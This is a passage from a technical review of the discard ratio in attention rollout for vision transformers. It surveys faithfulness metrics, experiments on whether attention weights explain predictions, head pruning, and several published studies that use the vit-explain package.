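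Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score leads to a different conclusion than either the summary or the count of wins. For gradient rollout, the difference is between −0.07 and 0.09 in all eight rows, which is roughly what a random map would get. For Grad-CAM, it ranges from −0.30 (Swin on blood cells) to 0.48 (DINO on blood cells). So Grad-CAM worked well on DINO and unreliably elsewhere, while gradient rollout may have provided almost no information about any of these networks. The comparison with a random map assumes that both tests covered pixels in the same way. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did, since it describes insertion as starting from a "blank or blurred image", and it has no random baseline to check against.

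These could be the only scores in this group for maps made with discarding. Barekatain and Glocker cite vit-explain for the method but don't state a discard ratio. If they ran the package at its usual 0.9, the column error in its normalising line could also have affected the maps.

Gradient rollout did much better on breast scans. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used a network that reads an MRI volume slice by slice and labels it as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They mention no discard step either. To see how much the class information contributes, they also made versions of the gradient methods that ignore the class, by averaging each map over the three classes and using absolute gradients.

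| Method, 116 test scans | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Plain attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |

Without the class, gradient rollout is no better than plain rollout, with almost the same deletion score and a lower insertion score. The gradients therefore seem to add mostly information about the class, although the averaged version also treats negative gradients differently. Plain rollout did no better than last-layer attention here, unlike on the wafer maps. This may be because rollout covers only the attention within a slice, and Poolpol and colleagues had to weight the slices separately by the attention of a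 second transformer.

The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the ranking may not hold for a better one.

### What replaces the missing patches

Jia and colleagues repeated their deletion test on the same network and heatmaps, using a blur instead of zeros. Rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and it fell from first to third among the four pairs of network and method. The researchers suggest that the network can still recognise a small cluster of failed chips after it is blurred. If so, the blurred test gives worse scores to maps that highlight small regions.

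Poolpol and colleagues compared four replacements for a patch: black, white, the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking, which hides the patch from the attention computation. The black and white values are well outside the range of the scans.

| Deletion score | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
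| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random order scored 0.355. The researchers attribute this to how unnatural the images become. A few extreme patches disrupt the network wherever they are, so the order hardly matters. Attention masking separates the maps from the random order much more clearly, and the researchers recommend it as the most principled choice.

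The shape of the deleted region may also reveal the class. If a map traces a bird exactly, deletion leaves a bird-shaped gap. The ROAD test, described in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024), addresses this by filling each gap with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. Vision transformers allow a simpler solution because they can run on an incomplete set of patches. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, leave the deleted patches out of the input and keep the correct positions for the rest. This suits tests of the discard ratio well because the test would remove whole patches, which are the units rollout scores.

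### Metrics that barely separate a map from noise

A faithfulness metric should at least give a map of random numbers a bad score. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten explanation methods with random maps on four common metrics that remove pixels cumulatively. The random maps did about as well as the real ones and beat some of the best-known methods. In one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30% of the pixels lowered the class probability by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by Chefer and colleagues' method, by last-layer attention or at random, so the ranking of the remaining pixels could hardly affect the score.

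Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), sorts the pixels into ten equal groups by score, replaces each group separately with the image's mean value and records how far the probability falls. It then compares every pair of groups. If the higher-scored group caused at least as large a fall as the other, the difference between their scores counts as positive, and otherwise as negative. The coefficient is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values.

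Suppose there are only three groups, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. The first group scores higher than the second, but removing it lowers the probability less, so this pair is in the wrong order and the difference between its scores counts as −0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and count as +0.5 and +0.2. The total is 0.4 out of a possible 1.0, so the coefficient is 0.4. A map that orders every pair correctly gets 1, and a random map gets about 0.

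| SaCo on ImageNet, average of three networks | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.184 | 0.378 |
| All layers | 0.245 | 0.456 |

Rollout, at 0.245, is better than random and somewhat better than last-layer attention. Adding gradients helps more than adding layers, which agrees with Ayyar and colleagues' results and with the breast scans. Wu and colleagues mention no discard step. Rollout's coefficient also varied with group size, from 0.337 with five groups to 0.196 with twenty.

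SaCo can underrate redundant clues because it removes only one group at a time. Suppose a picture of a ferry contains two clues, the hull and a date stamp, and either is enough for the network to predict "ferry". Removing one leaves the other in place, so both appear unimportant. Cumulative deletion eventually removes both, and the probability falls.

Nishankar and colleagues found an even less sensitive metric. Faithfulness correlation blanks random sets of pixels and measures whether sets with higher total scores change the output more. The averages for 13 methods on eight networks all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the 11 methods that run on every network did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). One reason is probably the default set size of 224 pixels. This is fewer than the 256 in a single patch and about 0.4% of the image, so blanking them may hardly change the output.

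A related metric, the faithfulness estimate, blanks 448 pixels at a time. On ViT-Base, plain rollout had the worst score of the 13 methods, −0.120, but the differences between methods were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Sparse maps and tied patches

A higher discard ratio tends to concentrate the map on fewer patches, and this alone can shift its test scores. Vandersmissen and Oramas showed this with two gradient methods whose heatmaps concentrate on scattered pixels. They blurred the finished heatmaps and tested them again on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

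| Method | Insertion, original | Insertion, blurred | Deletion, original | Deletion, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.059 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.565 | 0.101 | 0.109 |

Blurring a saliency map adds no information about the network, yet it improved insertion scores and worsened deletion scores. Discarding weak attention could improve deletion and worsen insertion. The effect may be weaker for rollout, which scores whole patches rather than isolated pixels, but someone who reported only deletion scores could still mistake a sparser map for a more faithful one.

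Vandersmissen and Oramas also found that images with good insertion scores tend to have bad deletion scores. They conclude that the two metrics are based on opposite ideas of a good explanation. Differences between the images could account for part of this pattern. If the network predicts an image's class with very high probability, that probability stays high for longer in both tests, which improves the insertion score but worsens the deletion score.

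The second problem is that many patches can tie with a score of exactly zero when the discard ratio is high. In the earlier example with five attention sinks and a ratio of 0.975, the other 191 patches would all be tied. Deletion still has to remove them in some order, and that order depends on the sorting routine. It might run from the top left of the image to the bottom right.

Suppose four patches in a ten-patch image show the object. Removing each of them lowers the probability by 0.2, so removing all four takes it from 0.9 to 0.1. Removing the other six has no effect. A sparse map gives positive scores to two of the object patches and zero to everything else. Deletion removes those two first, and the probability falls to 0.5. The remaining eight patches are tied, so the deletion score depends on the order in which the program removes them. The score is 0.26 if the other two object patches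 come next, 0.50 if they come last, and 0.38 on average if the order is random. The same map can therefore look excellent or mediocre, and the range of 0.24 is larger than the gap between rollout and last-layer attention on the wafer maps.

Enlarging the map with smooth interpolation before ranking the pixels hides the ties, but the order of the tied pixels then comes from the interpolation, not from the network's attention. Interpolation spreads each surviving patch's score onto its neighbours, so deletion removes the pixels around those patches next. This is often a sensible guess, since objects take up adjacent patches.

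Researchers could make a comparison of discard ratios fair in a few ways. They could shuffle the tied patches many times and average the scores. They could break ties using the same image's map at ratio 0, which would show whether moving the strongest patches to the front helps when the rest of the order stays the same. Or they could score only the start of the curve, like Poolpol and colleagues, who report deletion over the first 30%. Gradient rollout was ahead of Grad-CAM there, at 0.110 against 0.117, although the two tied over the whole curve. The cut would have to come before the sparsest map runs out of positive scores.

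SaCo handles ties differently. Two groups with equal scores have a difference of zero, so the pair doesn't count. If a map has positive scores only in its top group, only nine of the 45 pairs count. The map then gets a perfect 1 as long as removing that group lowers the probability at least as much as removing any other, even though the map doesn't rank the regions in the remaining 90% of the image. SaCo could therefore rise with the discard ratio because fewer pairs count.

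There is a little evidence that concentrating a map makes it less faithful. BiCAM has a temperature setting that flattens the attention weights before they enter the map, and Su and Luo tried three values on VOC. The two-way score rose from 0.447 at the sharpest setting to 0.463 at the middle one and 0.490 at the flattest. Overlap with the objects was highest at the middle setting, at 0.370, compared with 0.105 at the sharpest and 0.206 at the flattest. Discarding weak attention concentrates the weights instead of flattening them. The result may not carry over to discarding in rollout, because BiCAM is a different method and flattening doesn't set any weights to zero. But it shows that the setting with the best overlap isn't always the most faithful.

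### Selecting layers or weighting heads

Instead of removing weak entries from every layer, some methods drop whole layers or give some heads more weight. GMAR weights the heads by the size of their gradients before rollout. On the breast scans, Poolpol and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.445 and an insertion score of 0.531 for it, both worse than plain rollout's 0.413 and 0.565. Averaging GMAR over the classes changed almost nothing, so its weights apparently carry little information about the class. (The paper also has a deletion score of 0.412 for GMAR in the same setting. That figure matches the one for another method, Grad-SAM, down to its confidence interval, so it may be a copying error.)

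BiCAM leaves out the first third of the layers because Su and Luo regard them as noise for identifying a class. On VOC, using the last eight of twelve layers raised the overlap with objects from 0.284 to 0.370. Faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.475 with all twelve layers to 0.463 with eight. Using only the last layer lowered faithfulness to 0.350.

Mehri and colleagues replace the multiplication of layers. Their method, PLUS, calculates a separate map from each starting layer to the output and adds the maps together. SkipPLUS does the same but starts from the middle layer. They tested both on three vision transformers, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs for two and 2,000 X-rays for the third. The best overall results came from combining SkipPLUS with DecompX, which traces contributions through the whole network, not only through the attention weights. This combination scored best on every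 measure except insertion on the largest network, where it came close.

One of their failures is directly relevant to the discard step. ALTI-Rollout takes matrices that measure how much each token contributes to another, sets some entries to zero, and multiplies the matrices. On ViT-Base, the products were almost entirely zero and the maps scored worse than random ones. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to combining zeroing with multiplication, because a route disappears if any of its links is zero, whereas a sum would keep the contributions from other layers. The same method was competitive on the larger network, and another method that uses rollout avoided the problem on all three networks. Whether zeroing ruins a map therefore depends on the network and on which entries become zero, so a discard ratio that works on one model could fail on another.

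## What happens when attention is changed inside the model

The discard step edits a copy of the attention matrices after the model has made its prediction. The model uses every entry to make that prediction, which is the same at a discard ratio of 0 or 0.99. Covering patches of the image doesn't isolate the effect of the discarded entries, because it removes everything a patch contributes through both strong and weak connections. A direct test would be to set the weak entries to zero while the model runs and check whether the prediction stays the same.

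Researchers working on text began making changes like this in 2019, in a dispute over whether attention explains anything. Most of their models were recurrent networks with a single attention layer near the output. A recurrent network reads text word by word and keeps a running memory. These models are much simpler than a vision transformer, so it is easier to see why a change in attention did or didn't matter.

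### Shuffled and replaced weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights.

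One experiment randomly shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and measured the median change in the model's output. The change was often small even when one word had held a large share of the attention. For a negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006.

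They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" while the model's output stayed at 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

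Attention also agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. On film reviews, its rank correlation with input gradients averaged 0.37, and its correlation with the effect of deleting each word averaged about 0.30. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes every word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They concede that unimportant words may add noise to these figures, and that agreement could be strong for only the top few words. This second possibility is relevant to the discard ratio, because a high ratio keeps only the top entries.

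In one task, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, shuffling the attention weights did change the prediction a lot for patients who had the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are nearly conclusive evidence for the diagnosis, so the predicted probability falls when attention moves away from them.

The arithmetic of a weighted average accounts for both results. Let cⱼ be the score that the final layer would give to word j's vector alone, and aⱼ the word's attention weight. Before the final squashing into a probability, the score of the text is

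a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ.

If all the words have the same score, any set of attention weights gives the same answer. A BiLSTM makes the scores more similar because it passes information from each word to the others. The weights matter when a few words score very differently from the rest, as the name of a disease might.

The same formula gives the effect of discarding. If the discarded entries hold a share s of the attention, and the remaining weights are scaled back up to sum to 1, the score falls by

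s × (average score of the discarded entries − average score of the kept ones),

with both averages weighted by attention. In the earlier example row, ten patches hold 0.4 of the attention and the other 187 tokens hold 0.6. If the kept patches average 3.0 and the discarded tokens 2.8, discarding moves the score only from 2.88 to 3.0. If the discarded tokens average −1.0, it moves the score from 0.6 to 3.0. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so no inspection of the weights can tell which one applies. In a vision transformer the formula holds for one head's output in one layer, and the later layers can then enlarge or shrink the difference.

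### Which alternatives count

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. A trained model computes these weights with parameters it learned together with all its other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. The film reviews in their data average 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so very many sets of weights can produce the same output.

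Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest retrains the model with attention fixed to be uniform. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. The same check would be useful for a vision transformer, because the discard step gives the most influence to layers with concentrated attention, whether or not the model needs that concentration.

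Another test compared eight copies of the same model, each trained from a different random starting point. The attention weights for patients without diabetes already varied a good deal between copies, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less striking. The weights for short film-review sentences were stable.

For the other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a complete model, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They then used each model's weights to guide a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the adversary's weights described the text as well as the original's, they should have guided this network equally well.

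| F1 score | Original model | Uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

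Adversaries did exist, and on film reviews one reached an F1 score of 0.906 with attention weights that diverged from the originals by 0.405 on average. But the adversaries' weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. They were also poor guides on three of the four tasks, which showed that the original weights did carry information about which words matter.

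Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". A prediction can have several plausible explanations, and the existence of one doesn't make another false. A faithful explanation is harder to get. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly agree with Jain and Wallace that if a model can reach the same predictions with very different attention, looking at the attention doesn't show how the model gets from input to output.

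The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training adversaries failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures when the model compared two texts, but not when it classified a single text. An image classifier also takes a single input, so it is more like the single-text case, though this is only an analogy.

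### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closest to running the discard step inside a model. In trained text classifiers with five or ten classes, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again.

Researchers first removed one attention weight at a time from networks that attend to whole sentences. Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. The documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, so a single sentence was a substantial part of each.

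Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another, largest first, until the decision flipped. If large weights mark what the decision depends on, few removals should be enough. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order often beat the random order but did worse than the gradient order, even though the gradient order ignored the size of the weights. In ten of the 16 models that mix information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the documents. In all 16, documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

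Models that attend to hundreds of separate words often kept their decision until many of the small weights had been removed along with the large ones. Serrano and Smith conclude that the heavily weighted words were often not the reason for the decision. This is a reason to be careful about treating small weights as noise, but the result is harder to interpret because the remaining weights are scaled up. If the most heavily weighted words have 0.9 of the attention, removing them makes every remaining weight ten times larger. If the decision then stays the same, the weakly weighted words favour the same class, but they may have contributed little in the original run.

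The discard step removes the smallest weights first, the reverse of the order in Serrano and Smith's experiment. Either kind of removal can leave a decision unchanged if the text repeats the evidence for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removing the weakest 90% of the weights would change a prediction.

The results depended heavily on how much the model mixed information between words before applying attention. When Serrano and Smith took out the mixing step, it took far fewer removals to flip the decision, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Models that mixed information only between neighbouring words fell in between. A vision transformer mixes information between patches in every layer, so by this comparison its later attention weights should be among the less reliable.

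### Large weights on short vectors

Even without mixing, a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In their 2020 work on BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues write the output of a head as the sum of αⱼf(xⱼ), where αⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output transformation. They measure each token's contribution by the length of αⱼf(xⱼ). A token with a weight of 0.02 and a transformed vector of length 1 contributes 0.02, while one with a weight of 0.004 and a transformed vector of length 12 contributes 0.048. With a weight cutoff of 0.01, the discard step keeps the first token and removes the second, although the second contributes more than twice as much.

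In the BERT head with the greatest relative variation, the transformed vectors ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found a related pattern in the language model GPT-2, where some tokens that received little attention had very long value vectors. The paper suggests that a model could benefit from giving long vectors to tokens that always matter, because this would leave its attention free for tokens that matter only sometimes. If a vision transformer did this, the discard step would remove some of its most dependable connections.

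On average the lengths vary much less. Across BERT's heads, a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length, so accounting for length would change the order of two typical tokens only if their weights were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. The serious errors are mostly in special tokens. Weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator token, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so the separator's largest weights tended to fall on its shortest vectors. A cutoff on the weights alone may therefore be tolerable for most tokens but badly wrong for the few that receive the most attention. In vision transformers, the obvious candidates for this error are the high-norm tokens in the background, though some of these carry information that the model needs.

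Including the vector lengths improved the results when Kobayashi and colleagues checked them against known answers. They used a German-to-English translation system to work out which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 when they chose the word with the largest weight and 25.0 when they chose the one with the largest weighted vector. Averaged over all the layers, it fell from 68.5 to 60.4. The discard step could make the same change by ranking entries by αⱼ times the length of f(xⱼ), but it would then need to read the value vectors as well as the attention matrices. This ranking would still ignore direction, so two long vectors could cancel each other or be irrelevant to the class.

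In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo and colleagues (2024) compared the approaches mathematically, using a model with one attention layer and several heads. They derived formulas for explanations from gradients and from LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. They conclude that both are more insightful than the attention weights alone. The weighted average above shows why, since gradients and removals both respond to the scores c, whereas attention contains only the weights a. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that several studies of attention in convolutional networks and transformers reached the same negative conclusion. Rollout combines more layers than those standard methods, but it uses the same kind of weights.

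### Pruning heads in vision transformers

In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) pruned one head at a time in an image classifier with 12 layers of 12 heads. They set the head's entire attention matrix to zero and measured the effects on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They could also prune only part of a head, such as the attention between the CLS token and the patches.

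One photograph shows an overskirt in front of a fence, and the model's top two predictions were both types of fence. Pruning one head in the last layer sharply raised the probability of "overskirt". The effect came entirely from the attention between the CLS token and the patches, and in this head the CLS token attended strongly to the fence. A heatmap that highlights the fence would be faithful to the mistaken prediction, even though it would look wrong to most people. The example supports treating strong attention as evidence of what drove the prediction, at least in that head.

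In another photograph, two heads in the last layer had opposite effects on the probability of "sunglass". Pruning the head that attended to a face with sunglasses lowered the probability, while pruning the head that attended to a sports jersey raised it. Mean fusion would combine the face and the jersey in one map without showing that they support different classes, and discarding the weak entries would leave both in place.

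A prediction can also depend on attention that carries no information from the image. For a photograph of a macaw, removing the CLS token's attention to itself in one head of the first layer had an important effect on the prediction, even though the CLS token is still the same for every image at that point. This is presumably because the later layers were trained with that attention present. The same entry hardly affects vit-explain's map.

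Pruning a single head can make it seem less important than it is. Li and colleagues found a head in the second layer that makes each patch attend to the patch above it. Removing it greatly changed that layer's output but hardly affected the final prediction, because a head in the next layer does the same thing. An attention entry that seems unnecessary when removed alone may be necessary once its substitute is also removed, and a discard ratio of 0.9 removes thousands of entries at once.

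Some heads make a model worse at a given task. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) weakened selected heads in CLIP's image encoder without retraining it. In each chosen head, they multiplied the attention to all image patches by 0.1, then rescaled every row to sum to 1. In matching captions to photographs, weakening the single most harmful head raised average recall from 79.9 to 81.1, and weakening all the individually harmful heads together raised it to 82.5. On separate test images, average recall rose from 81.1 to 82.6.

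The scaling has little effect when the CLS token holds little of a row's attention. If attention is uniform and the CLS token holds only 0.5%, the patches still have 95% afterwards, because almost everything in the row shrinks by the same factor. If the CLS token holds half of the row, the patches' share falls from 50% to 9%. The gains also depended on the type of image. In a later test with heads chosen by a search algorithm, the share of captions matched correctly on the first try rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% for non-natural ones. So attention that is noise for one purpose can be useful for another. The method reduces strong and weak entries in a head alike, so it doesn't test the effect of weak attention alone.

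Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested whether attention predicts importance in models that answer questions about pictures. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. To block a head, they replaced the information it took from the image with average values rather than zeros, which can put a network into a state that never occurred in training. When they blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect. They therefore blocked many random combinations of heads and used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution.

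A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how much attention it gave to the image. Attention and contribution were more closely related for individual image tokens. Their correlation was 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so attention accounted for about half of the variation in contribution. Kim and colleagues think this explains why other researchers can drop the image tokens that get little attention and keep most of a model's performance. This is the best support here for the idea behind the discard step. But many tokens with high attention were unnecessary, and a few background tokens contributed. The models also differ from an image classifier because the attention runs from text tokens to image tokens that a separate encoder has already processed.

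Kim and colleagues found that restoring 80% of the effect took relatively few heads, while removing 80% of it took many more. The gap grew with the size of the model, probably because large models have spare heads that do similar work. A small set of connections can therefore be enough for a prediction without being the only set the model uses. Even if the entries kept at a discard ratio of 0.9 could support the prediction by themselves, the map might leave out others that also supported it.

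### Patches that carry the rest of the image

Every heatmap over patches relies on some link between a token and its place in the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how strong this link is in classifiers whose explanations show how much each part of an object, such as a bird's wing, contributed to a decision. They fed each part through the transformer without the other patches, so that its tokens could not take in information from elsewhere in the image. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

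| Accuracy on bird species (%) | Original | Parts encoded alone | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

The exception, SOP, already processes groups of features separately. The other classifiers had relied on context that leaked into each part's tokens. When Tomczyk and colleagues covered a part's pixels in the complete image, these classifiers and one similar model still assigned the part 62% to 108% of its original evidence.

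Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input, because these networks had never processed a wing by itself. Retraining reduces that problem but can also fix unrelated ones. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 84.7% after retraining in isolation, so the original version must have been poorly trained for that task. The retrained scores are therefore not a reliable measure of how much isolation lowers accuracy.

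Attention rollout partly accounts for leakage because it traces how patches mix. A high discard ratio makes it less able to do so, because the shorter routes that remain treat each token as if it held mostly its own patch. Tomczyk and colleagues found that tokens can hold a lot of information from other parts of the image. They removed strong and weak connections between parts together, so their results don't show which kind carried the leaked information. If much of it came through many weak connections, discarding them would make the map show the evidence in the wrong part of the image.

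### Models built with fewer connections

A model can also be trained to work without some of its connections, so the map doesn't have to leave them out. Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier like this, called IsoPartFormer. It processes each part of the object separately until the last few layers, where parts exchange information only in pairs, and it reports the contribution of each part and pair. On birds, aircraft and cars, it was 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the same model with full attention. The largest version scored 91.9% on birds, compared with 92.6% with full attention.

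The explanations improved much more than the accuracy fell. The contribution IsoPartFormer assigns to a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. In an earlier stage of the design, with the transformer unchanged, isolating the parts raised this correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. A classifier trained with full attention may depend heavily on distant patches even though the task hardly requires them.

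The effect on accuracy depends on which connections are kept. When Shi and colleagues restricted a vision transformer's attention to small windows, accuracy fell by more than eight points. Their windows cut across objects, whereas IsoPartFormer keeps the patches of a part together and starts from a large model already trained with full attention. Neither experiment selected connections by strength, as the discard step does.

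A sparse attention function can also make this selection because, unlike softmax, it can assign weights of exactly zero. Jain and Wallace recommend sparse attention because the inputs it selects are then responsible for the output by construction. If every layer of a vision transformer used it, plain rollout would already omit the unused connections, without a discard ratio. The map would still ignore the value vectors, and a selected token could still carry information from other patches.

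### Running the discard step in the forward pass

None of these experiments removes the weakest 90% of the attention entries from a running vision transformer. A researcher could test this without any training. For each photograph, they would run the model normally and note which entries vit-explain would discard in each layer. They would then run it again with those entries set to zero in all the heads, and record how often the predicted class stays the same and how far its probability moves. The entries should come from the first run, because removing connections in an early layer changes the attention in later ones, and the heatmap describes the original attention.

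Scaling the remaining weights back up, as Serrano and Smith did, would test a different model from the one the map represents. In the map, discarding shifts weight from attention to the residual path, whereas scaling each row to sum to 1 inside the model would return attention to full strength. Leaving the rows unscaled is closer to the map, because each block of a vision transformer standardises the size of its input, so mainly the proportions of attention and the residual path matter. Both versions are worth running. If a row loses every entry, it can't be scaled, but the researcher could substitute the head's average output, much as Kim and colleagues did.

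Two comparisons would help interpret the result. One removes randomly chosen entries that hold the same total attention, to test whether the prediction is robust to losing that much. The other keeps each row's discarded total but spreads it evenly over the discarded entries. If the prediction holds after this change but not when the entries are set to zero, it depends on the weak attention as a rough average of the scene, which a map of a few selected patches could not show.

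If the prediction stays the same after the removal, the researcher could draw the map from the second run instead of the first, so that the map is based only on attention connections that were present when the model gave its answer.

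## How published studies have used the discard ratio

In most of the studies in this section, the researchers or specialists they consulted looked at the heatmaps and judged whether the highlighted regions made sense. None of the studies checked the heatmaps by changing attention inside the model. This section covers a sample of published studies, and only two of them name vit-explain.

### Street views and mental health

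In *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images*, Khodorivsko and Spigler trained networks to estimate a neighbourhood's mental health from a single photograph. They used a Dutch health survey of 540,000 adults to sort neighbourhoods into four classes by the share of residents at high risk of depression or anxiety, from under about 5% to over 14%, and used these classes as labels. Only 119 neighbourhoods were in the highest class, so the researchers took 20 images from each of those and fewer from each neighbourhood in the other classes. This gave 9,879 images in four classes of similar size.

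Their vision transformer, DeiT-Base, chose the right class for 43% of the test images, compared with 25% for random guessing. Counting an adjacent class as correct raised its score to 84%, but always answering "low" would have scored about 76% on that measure. They split the images at random, apparently without keeping each neighbourhood's images together, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising particular neighbourhoods.

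The study set the discard ratio to 0.8 to make its heatmaps clearer, leaving about 7,760 of the 38,809 entries in each layer. It produced maps with maximum, minimum and mean fusion. The highlights often fell in the middle of an evenly coloured field or sky, and the maps for the ten most certain predictions were as uninformative as those for the ten least certain.

The maps may still have been faithful. Nine of the ten "very low risk" images that the network classified correctly with the most certainty showed fields and wide skies without buildings. If the network recognises this class by the absence of buildings, the empty field is the evidence, and a map is correct to highlight the middle of it. Covering the highlighted patches would have tested this, but Khodorivsko and Spigler only inspected the maps.

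The researchers also applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel raises or lowers a class score. It too produced blobs of extreme values on plain road, pavement and foliage. SHAP doesn't use rollout, so the discard step can't have caused these blobs. They could be noise in SHAP's estimates, or the network may use those areas. High-norm tokens are another possible cause of the highlights in the rollout maps, but nobody measured the norms.

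The low accuracy limits what this case can show about the method. A network that is right 43% of the time may rely on many weak clues spread across the picture, and a map with a few bright regions would represent those clues badly at any discard ratio. The best DeiT model also had only five trainable layers. If these were transformer layers, the other seven kept the weights they had before training on the street images, so more than half of the attention matrices in the rollout would reflect how a general image classifier processes a street.

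Khodorivsko and Spigler call their method "gradient rollout" in the abstract, but the function they name in their supplement is for plain rollout. Plain rollout ignores the class, so it couldn't have shown why the model rated a street "moderate" rather than "high" risk. The study does show that a ratio chosen for clarity can still give maps that people can't interpret. We can't tell from it whether 0.8 made these maps better or worse, because it has no maps of the same images at other ratios.

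### Retinal photographs

Medical researchers have sometimes been more satisfied with their maps. In *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, Du, Zheng and Wang (2026) built a network that separates healthy eyes from those with hypertensive disease, diabetic disease, or changes linked to Alzheimer's or Parkinson's. On 520 patients from a separate centre, its AUC was 0.944, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They name vit-explain version 0.1.0 but do not state the discard ratio, head fusion method or choice of layers.

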